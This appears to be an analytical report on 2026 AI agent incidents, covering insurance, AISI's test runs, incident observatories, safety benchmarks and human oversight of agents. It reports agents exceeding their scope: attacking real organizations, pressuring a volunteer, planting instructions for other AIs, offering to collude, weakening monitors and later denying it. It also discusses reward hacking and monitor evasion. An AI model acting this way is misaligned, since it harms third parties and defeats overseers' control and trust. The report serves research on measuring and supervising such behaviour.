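In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for much of the American market, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury linked to generative AI from general liability policies. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG had no immediate plans to do so. The standard exclusions are optional,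 and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies. General liability policies would not help much with the refunds, with or without the exclusions, because they cover claims by others and not money that a company pays out by mistake.

Cyber insurance is a better fit, but it usually covers losses caused by an intruder. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database with valid credentials, so a typical policy probably wouldn't have to pay, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* Some policies also set a much lower limit for AI claims, so a policy with $5 million of cover might pay at most $500,000 for one.

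When an agent attacks another company, the victim may be better insured than the company that ran the agent. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorized access by a person or a program. The operator's liability insurance generally applies only if someone alleges that the operator did something wrong, which is harder if nobody can identify a human error. How insurers and courts will apply these policies to agents remains uncertain.

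Some insurers see a new market. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell will offer a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 1, 2027. The policy is meant to cover agents that exceed their authority, skip a required approval or send money to the wrong place. Armilla, another specialist, tests a model before insuring it and refuses to cover anything related to medical diagnosis. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), one real estate company tried to insure its agent as a regular employee but had to buy a special policy.

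Insurers are most worried about a fault in one widely used model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. Thousands of simultaneous claims are much harder to insure, because insurers rely on most customers not having a disaster in the same year.

### Losses that other people bear

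A company's own calculation can be correct and still leave out much of the harm. Suppose the refund agent also wrongly refuses 100 requests a month, worth $60 each. Customers lose $6,000, which appears as a gain in the retailer's accounts. A retailer that adjusts the agent to produce the best monthly result therefore has a reason to make it too strict. Few customers will sue over $60, though some will complain or shop elsewhere.

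If regulators find out, they can correct this by fining the retailer or making it repay everyone. Deployers who favor pricing risks should therefore want rules that make companies pay for harm to outsiders, since the price of a risk would otherwise leave out that harm.

Rules like these work less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 million uses an agent with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage to others. The expected damage is $1 million a year. But the company can lose only $10 million, so it counts the risk as $10,000 a year, and an agent that saves it $50,000 a year seems worth using. A law could require the company to insure against the full $1 billion. The premium would probably exceed the savings, and the company would have to restrict the agent or give it up. If no insurer would sell the policy, the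 company couldn't legally use the agent.

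## Do the incidents reveal a tendency in agents or faults in testing?

An insurer pricing a policy for an agent needs to know how often agents exceed their authorized scope and whether better controls would stop them. Both answers depend on why the incidents of 2026 happened. Jensen Huang blames faults in how companies set up their tests. Supporters of a slowdown think the agents themselves tend to exceed their scope, and that this tendency will do more damage as agents become more capable.

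### Four explanations

The table sets out the main explanations, what each one predicts, and a fact that each has trouble with.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Awkward fact |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded success by any method | Agents break limits in many settings, especially on hard tasks, even after testers fix the setup | Anthropic's newest model stopped by itself |
| Somebody set up the test wrongly | The behavior disappears once the setup is right | Agents weakened monitors during ordinary work at OpenAI |
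| The agent believed it was in a simulation | It stops once it concludes that the target is real | In two runs, Claude Opus 4.7 identified a real company and carried on without calling it part of the exercise |
| The instructions left a gap | A clear prohibition prevents the behavior | OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified flaw |

Training could have taught the agents to cheat without anyone intending it, because grading only the result doesn't distinguish a solution from a trick. Training can also cause odd behavior that has little to do with success. One example may be the OpenAI agent that, after its context was reset, wrote programs to copy outgoing email, according to Hindustan Times.

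Instructions can conflict as well as omit things. Mint gives the example of an agent that is told to finish a job, preserve a safety feature and follow a model answer, and may prioritize the wrong one. Such a conflict could explain why an OpenAI agent removed a program's monitoring to match a reference version. It doesn't explain why the agent later denied the removal, since its recorded reasoning had acknowledged it.

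More than one explanation can be true of the same incident. A fault in the setup gives the agent an opportunity, and training affects whether the agent takes it, so an incident may require both. The Hugging Face attack needed a shared service, tasks with no solution, and models that OpenAI had trained to persist. OpenAI called the attack a byproduct of the models "attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations," which is compatible with every row of the table.

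The best evidence therefore comes from cases where only one cause changes. A British test came fairly close to this by accident.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The agent that used invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code was one of many that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing that week. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In each run, an agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

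AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that no agent broke out of its sandbox, because the agents already had internet access.

From July 25 to 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Besides the malicious code, they sent harmful files to real people, planted instructions for other AI systems to find, and left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of its security alert and has found no resulting harm.

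The share of runs with unsanctioned actions was 10/122, or 8.2%. So few runs leave a lot of uncertainty, which Wilson's formula for a 95% interval expresses as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. The result is about 4.5% to 14.4%. The table applies the same formula to each group of models.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with such actions | Share of runs (95% interval) |
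|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 20.9% (11.4 to 35.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.9% (0.5 to 14.5) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% (0 to 8.0) |
| All | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8.2% (4.5 to 14.4) |

Mythos 5 misbehaved much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although both models had the same internet access and the same kind of task, so the setup alone doesn't easily explain the difference. If the two had the same underlying rate of misbehavior and the runs were independent, the chance of Mythos 5 misbehaving this much more often would be less than 2%.

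But the runs weren't fully independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but this is weak evidence about any one of them because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model as prone to unsanctioned actions as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without one.

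AISI's account of the causes includes something from every row of the first table. The agent was persistent, and in a number of runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope. Nobody had told it not to use the internet against real people, because AISI hadn't thought that necessary. AISI also can't tell how far the agent thought it was in a fictional scenario, and its technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open whether the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

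The misconfigured prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior," presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

### Why 8.2% is not a rate for ordinary use

The 8.2% rate comes from agents that were told to hack something, had open internet access and ran without cyber filters. A traveler's agent isn't told to hack anything and usually runs with its filters on. Its rate could be far lower, but nobody can calculate it from AISI's runs.

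Two hacking tests can give very different rates. Anthropic counted six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. AISI's rate was roughly 1,900 times as high, although both sets of runs included Mythos 5. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into a real organization's systems, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions whether or not they succeeded. AISI also ran one hard challenge repeatedly, whereas Anthropic's total probably includes many easier tasks that gave an agent no reason to look elsewhere.

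AISI and a second independent tester disclosed on the same day that their agents had acted against real organizations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, argues in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents show a "concerning convergence of behaviors," including deception and taking resources without permission. It places the incidents at level 2 on its scale of warnings.

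If the agents share a tendency, different organizations should see similar incidents. However, AISI writes that testers commonly allowed open internet access and disabled filters, so several organizations could have made the same mistake independently. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 2 as either isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point the same way, so the level doesn't settle the question. Evidence from outside the tests would be more useful.

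### More than 1,600 reported incidents

The largest collection of cases from ordinary use belongs to the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs with UK government funding. By late summer 2026, the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents that year, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). More than 300 were from July, almost twice as many as in June.

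Most of the observatory's cases are less drastic than its name suggests. It counts an incident when there is clear evidence suggesting scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) or related behavior such as ignoring an instruction. In one case, an Australian gym member's agent removed somebody else from the waiting list for a popular class to make room for its user. The agent exceeded its authorized scope, but people could still stop it.

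Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, explain how the observatory finds its cases, using data from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026:

1. **Collection.** Software searched X, the social network, for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. It found 3,391,950.
2. **Screening.** A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
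3. **Scoring.** Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means that scheming or something like it is more plausible than an ordinary error, though the evidence may be partial or the behavior minor. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. **Removing duplicates.** The team merged posts about the same event and excluded experiments, which left 698 incidents.

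Most of these cases were near the bottom of the scale. The model gave 516 of them a 5, 152 a 6, 29 a 7, one an 8 and none a 9. In the case that scored 8, an agent offered code to a widely used software project. After a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which hadn't explicitly called for anything like this.

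To check the model's scoring, two experts graded 52 posts by hand. The model agreed with the experts' consensus about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 between the model and the consensus and 0.70 between the two experts.

This check still can't show how many of the 895 posts are false alarms, because real cases were so rare among the posts the model scored. If the model wrongly gave a 5 or more to one in 500 of the posts that weren't real cases, it would produce about 365 false alarms, or two-fifths of the total. A sample of 52 is much too small to detect an error that rare. Screenshots can also be fake, though the model was instructed to give lower scores to jokes, advertisements and implausible claims.

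The count probably omits far more cases than it wrongly includes. A case is counted only if somebody notices the behavior, recognizes it as unusual and posts it on X, and most of the people who did so in 2026 were software developers. A bank whose agent misbehaved would have good reasons not to disclose it.

Even so, the cases show that agents also ignore instructions, get around safeguards and deceive users when they are not being tested, which rules out the simplest version of the claim that only faulty testing is to blame. They also make it less reassuring to explain an agent's bad behavior by its belief that it was in a simulation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found models that mistook ordinary requests for tests and adjusted their behavior. If agents behave worse when they think nothing is real, this mistake could also cause harm in ordinary use.

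The cases are weaker evidence of motive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues admit that poor understanding may explain the most damaging cases, including the 13-hour outage involving Amazon's Kiro, better than scheming does.

### Counts without a total

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month of that study to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more people talking about AI doesn't explain the whole increase. But more people may also have been using agents. If people gave agents 10 million tasks in the first month and 50 million in the last, for example, the rate would have gone from 6.5 incidents per million tasks to 6.4. Nobody has published the real totals, so the observatory can't say whether agents are behaving worse.

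The size of a count also depends on what somebody decides to collect, as the table shows.

| Collection | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X with evidence of scheming or related behavior, in 2026 | More than 1,600 |
| METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Documented cases of agents deliberately acting against users' intentions | 44 |
| AI Incident Database | New records of AI incidents, February to April 2026 | 109 |
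| OECD's incident monitor | The report of 300 incidents in July | 1 |

METR scores its cases on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and how much it tried to hide, and 25 of the 44 involve both. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that not all of the database's 109 records describe events from those three months. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, filed all of July's cases under one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). These numbers are correct, but none of them measures how dangerous the agents are.

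A total number of tasks matters just as much when a company has seen no failures. Suppose that an agent has completed n tasks without one. If it fails at a rate r and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a record of no failures in 10,000 tasks is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million tasks. A shop might accept 300 unwanted emails but is unlikely to accept 300 deleted databases, so whether that rate is good enough depends on the kind of failure.

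The limit is higher if some failures go unnoticed. If the company detects a fraction d of them, the rule becomes 3/(n × d). If it detects a third, the same 10,000 tasks are consistent with up to 900 failures in a million. The old record is also weaker evidence about a new model, whose failure rate may differ. Companies now replace their models every few months, so a deployer that runs a modest number of tasks may never complete enough with one model to rule out a rare disaster.

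### Whether safety tests agree

Waiting for agents to complete millions of real tasks would take too long, so developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test tasks. If agents had one general tendency to misbehave, a model that did badly on one safety benchmark would probably do badly on others.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 such benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench puts an agent under pressure to meet a target and records whether it breaks legal or ethical rules to do so. The table gives unsafe scores for four of the models, so lower is better.

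| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 ranked last on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but first on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement across the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. They got 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

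The benchmarks may still be sound, since an agent that rarely breaks rules on its own initiative may follow an instruction planted by a stranger. But the result is evidence against a single tendency that makes some models less safe in every respect. It also means that a developer could choose a benchmark on which its model looks safe.

The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is more worrying, because both test prompt injection. GPT-5.4 failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. InjecAgent may have been too easy, since 10 of the 12 models never failed it. The 100% failure rates on AgentDojo are also surprising. Li and colleagues consider them genuine because the pattern held across several simulated workplaces, but a scoring error common to all those workplaces would produce the same pattern.

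ODCV-Bench is the most relevant to the incidents because it involves neither a malicious user nor an attacker. Across the 12 models, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from 12% to 67%. This variation, like AISI's runs, suggests that the model matters and not just the test. The setting also matters. In another benchmark in the review, removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

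The evidence so far suggests that agents do have a tendency to misbehave, though it depends heavily on circumstances. Under pressure to finish a task, many current models will sometimes use methods that their users wouldn't approve of, and some models do this much more often than others. Faults in the setup make this more likely and largely determine how much damage it does. Those faults don't fully explain the behavior, but Huang is right that fixing them would prevent a lot of harm.

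Benchmarks are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen in ordinary work. Of the 40 in the review, 34 used simplified sandboxes and only one ran in a live environment. Nobody has checked their results against records of real incidents. No benchmark tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction during compaction, although that seems to have happened in the incident with Summer Yue's inbox.

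### What would settle the question

Controlled experiments could separate the causes. AISI could repeat its challenge while varying, one at a time, whether the task is solvable, whether agents are given an explicit prohibition, and whether they are told clearly that the internet is real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% of runs to 4%, it would need about 550 runs of each version, compared with the 122 it ran in total. Testers can also look for misalignment in jobs that aren't about hacking. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests whether models sabotage safety research while they work as coding assistants.

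Experiments would explain why agents exceed their scope, but not how much people should worry about the agents they use. To show that, companies would need to publish failure rates per task in normal use, with the usual safeguards on, and let outsiders check them. The essay *we should start looking for scheming in the wild* made a similar proposal, that a developer search the records of real tasks and calculate what fraction involve scheming. A useful figure would also separate minor failures from serious ones and attempts from successes, and include an estimate of how many failures the search missed.

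Companies don't yet publish this. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misalignment more regularly, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). The company wrote that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves." Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called the framework a step in the right direction, but pointed out that the process is internal and voluntary.

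The framework produces reports of individual cases, which OpenAI says don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. In one report, OpenAI found 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. That would be a serious defect if the model wrote 100 summaries, but a rare one if it wrote 100 million. The observatory also wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports, but a longer list still wouldn't show how often incidents occur without a total to compare it with.

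If outsiders confirmed that failures nearly disappear when deployers set permissions properly and give clear instructions, Huang's explanation would be mostly right. If the same models kept exceeding their scope in well-configured products, and newer models did so more often on comparable tasks, the case for a slowdown would be much stronger. Some of the records needed to check this already exist in the data that OpenAI was searching this autumn for past intrusions.

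## Can people supervise what agents do?

Containment limits what an agent can reach, but somebody still has to catch the bad choices that its permissions allow. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve the agent's actions. Critics of full autonomy also rely on human approval, because they want people to make the final decisions.

### What makes approval meaningful

Suppose a travel company asks an employee to approve its booking agent's actions. A message appears on her screen: "Cancel booking 48213?" To answer it properly, she needs four things:

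- **Information.** She can see whether the customer asked for this and what it will cost.
- **Time.** She can look up the booking before she answers.
- **Skill.** She knows fares well enough to notice that canceling the outbound flight may also cancel the return.
- **Authority.** She can refuse without her manager complaining that she is slowing the agent down.

If one of these is missing, her click has little effect on what the agent does, but she may still get the blame for it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against this arrangement, which researchers call a moral crumple zone. The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and an employee with no real control can similarly protect the company by taking the blame for a bad decision.

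Information alone isn't enough, as OpenAI's handling of the June alert before the Hugging Face attack showed.

### Approving everything, approving some things, or looking afterwards

If the booking agent takes 500 actions a day and the employee spends 30 seconds checking each one, she needs 4 hours and 10 minutes a day. Thirty seconds is rather short for looking up a booking, and at two minutes each she would need almost 17 hours.

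The company could instead show her only the riskiest 5%. She would then review 25 actions in about 13 minutes, or spend five minutes on each and still finish in about two hours. But something has to sort the actions first, and she never sees a harmful action that the sorting puts in the wrong pile. The share of harmful actions she stops is

C = s × r

where s is the share that the sorting sends to her and r is the chance that she recognizes one when she sees it. If s is 80% and r is 90%, she stops 72% of them. If the sorting is no better than picking actions at random, s is 5%, and she stops fewer than one in twenty, however careful she is.

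Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards doesn't delay the agent, and it lets the reviewer see a whole task at once. If an agent reserves 40 seats one at a time, someone checking each reservation may not notice a problem that is obvious in the day's record. However, reviewing afterwards only works for actions that can be undone, so irreversible ones still need approval in advance.

### How many mistakes people catch

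Anthropic, which has a stake in the result, ran the largest experiment on approving single actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most approval requests in its coding agent with an automated check. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the researchers changed an approval request to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run.

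Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. But Anthropic's records of ordinary use aren't very encouraging either. Users approve 97% of individual requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests turned off. So users get little practice at refusing, though the 97% doesn't prove that they have stopped reading the requests. Most requests are harmless, and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

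Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. This may be because a plan is easier to judge than a single command, or because people have stronger opinions about plans. The rejected plans weren't necessarily dangerous, but the rejection rate suggests that people engage more when asked about what they want.

Mistakes are also hard to spot when they cause no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the checks fail, or had a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily noticed the failures, but they often missed the undetected defects while feeling highly confident. Sometimes this was because they ran only generic checks, and sometimes because they misread evidence of the defect.

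In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clearer display helps people supervise an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 people used the agent's existing display, which lists each step and adds summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent's log showed that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held two.

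The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

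People are not very good at finding errors without AI, either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials in which experimenters gave scientific reviewers papers with deliberate errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors, and short training helped only modestly. These reviewers were experts with only one paper to read, which is a much easier job than approving 500 actions a day.

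### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that practice makes people worse at supervising agents, which would make low catch rates more worrying. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." Theirs is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Two of the three also wrote the paper against fully autonomous agents.

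The paper's argument begins with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related bias, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. Requests for approval also interrupt the user's work, and after enough of them people stop paying close attention. The paper calls this approval fatigue. It also repeats Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without practice.

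Training could then make the problem worse, because developers can use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a model. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training on those approvals would reward such summaries. This would be a kind of reward hacking in which the agent scores well because the reviewer isn't paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but have not shown that it has happened.

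One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine gives users documents to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions while a long plan is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The paper replies that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more because it offers them. The browser study supports this reply, since a better display made people faster and more confident but not much more accurate.

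The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting damage. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, and a night's sleep might reverse it. The paper's evidence for longer-term effects of language models comes partly from users' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Nobody seems to have followed agents' supervisors for long enough to find out whether their skills fade.

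### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of supervision in an ordinary workplace. It covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the product.

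The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when AI wrote around 90% of the pull requests. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | About 19% | About 84% |
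| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell, but the number they reviewed more than doubled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89, and no colleague read the other 11. By the end, there were 310 for every original 100. People reviewed roughly 211 of them, and the number that no colleague had read grew ninefold, to about 99.

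This didn't obviously lower quality. The merge rate stayed nearly flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers also kept scrutinizing AI-written code. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

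He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower or less visible harms. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers become more lenient, and not every defect, service failure or piece of hard-to-maintain code leads to a reversal. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or many of the skipped reviews would have found little anyway. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers finished code at one company, so it doesn't show whether people would stop an agent that was about to do something it shouldn't.

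Evidence from public software projects is mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in a large collection received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. In the AI projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. People seem to review some of what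 agents write closely and not review the rest.

### Checks that grow with the stakes

If reviewers' attention is limited, it makes sense to focus it where a mistake would do the most harm. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should work without interruption when the stakes are low and the outcome is fairly certain, and that the system should require more of the reviewer as the stakes or the uncertainty increase. For example, the booking agent might change a seat without asking, but the employee would have to write down a reason before it canceled a family's whole trip. Permissions would also depend on the stakes. Agents would have standing access for routine work, but only temporary access, granted task by task, to something like medical records.

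The proposal is partly a response to alarm fatigue, in which people who hear too many false alarms stop reacting to real ones. Its weak point is measuring uncertainty. According to the paper itself, current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. A confidently mistaken agent would trigger no extra check, although that is when the reviewer is needed most.

Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many agents one expert can oversee with an acceptable error rate. Managers have a similar limit, called the span of control. The paper doesn't give a number, and it presents a framework rather than an experiment. Several other proposals go further, as the table shows.

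| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Let an automated check handle routine actions | Anthropic tested it against 1,053 people, and it caught far more planted commands |
| Show the agent's assumptions more clearly | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found faster review but no meaningful gain in accuracy |
| Train reviewers to find errors | Modest gains in a trial of scientific peer review, which didn't involve agents |
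| Have reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's | Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into AI assistance, with no new trial on agents |
| Rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and keep approval away from anyone who benefits from it | Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other work, with no new trial on agents |
| Increase checks with stakes and uncertainty | Tomašev and colleagues propose it without testing the whole scheme |

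### How far automated monitors can help

The optimistic view is that software can read what agents do and pass on to people only the few cases that need judgment. Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence for this. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. In that experiment, the check alone would have stopped 89.0% of the 1,053 commands, and also asking a person about every command would have raised that only to 89.6%, or 943 commands.

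Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A check that catches 89% of the dangerous actions misses 110. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the safe actions, people receive 9,990 false alarms along with 890 real ones. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 91 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for all million actions. But about 11 out of every 12 alarms would be false, and reviewers could easily get into the habit of dismissing them. The 1% is only an illustration, because Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands its check would have blocked in the experiment.

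Adding monitors helps if they make different mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A monitor may likewise find it harder to notice a check that an agent never made than a bad command that it ran.

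Pooling monitors can also increase false alarms, which this test didn't measure. If each of nine monitors wrongly flagged 5% of safe actions, independently of the others, 37% of safe actions would get at least one flag. In practice, monitors tend to share errors, which reduces the false alarms but also the benefit of having nine. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes once researchers accounted for shared errors.

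The main difficulty is that monitoring may become less reliable as models advance. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Planting errors on purpose

Most research on supervising AI is either theoretical or based on controlled studies of rather artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). To learn whether people can supervise agents, researchers need to run trials in real workplaces, planting harmless errors among an agent's actions and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors as a routine check on reviewers, who could take a break or get more training after missing one. They also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could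 misuse the results to judge performance.

Anthropic's experiment came close to such a trial, but each tester saw only one planted command, in an unfamiliar environment. A better trial would test experienced reviewers during their own work, at their normal speed and with their normal targets. Errors would have to be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. The planted errors should range from obvious ones to silent ones. Researchers should also count how often reviewers refuse harmless actions, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error.

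This would not be very expensive. To have an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 50% from one of 60%, researchers would need about 390 planted errors for each arrangement they compare. If one action in 200 is a planted error and each reviewer checks 500 actions a day, 20 reviewers would see that many errors in eight working days. Researchers would actually need somewhat more errors, because one reviewer's mistakes are not independent of each other. Finding out whether skills fade would take much longer, since researchers would have to test the same people again after they had supervised agents for months.

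Human approval would be a real safeguard if experienced reviewers caught nine errors in ten at that volume, and Mitchell and colleagues' worry would look exaggerated. If they caught one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, companies would have little reason to count approval as protection and would need to rely more on narrow permissions, automated checks and reversible actions.

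## Do commercial interests explain the disagreement?

Most of the executives in this dispute sell products whose sales depend partly on who wins it, so their commercial interests may influence their views. Anthropic's experiment on approval requests supported a feature that the company had just made the default in its product. Nvidia was selling the platform that it believed could have stopped the Hugging Face breach.

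### What each company sells

| Company | What it sells | Public position | How the position could pay | What fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for training and running AI | No slowdown and no new AI laws, but more testing | Faster development uses more chips | Huang promised to stop supplying unsafe developers |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude models | A slower pace, with a law requiring audits | Rules could burden smaller rivals, and a slowdown could protect a lead | It delayed its own next model |
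| OpenAI | ChatGPT and access to its models | A slower pace, with limits on superintelligence | The same | It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
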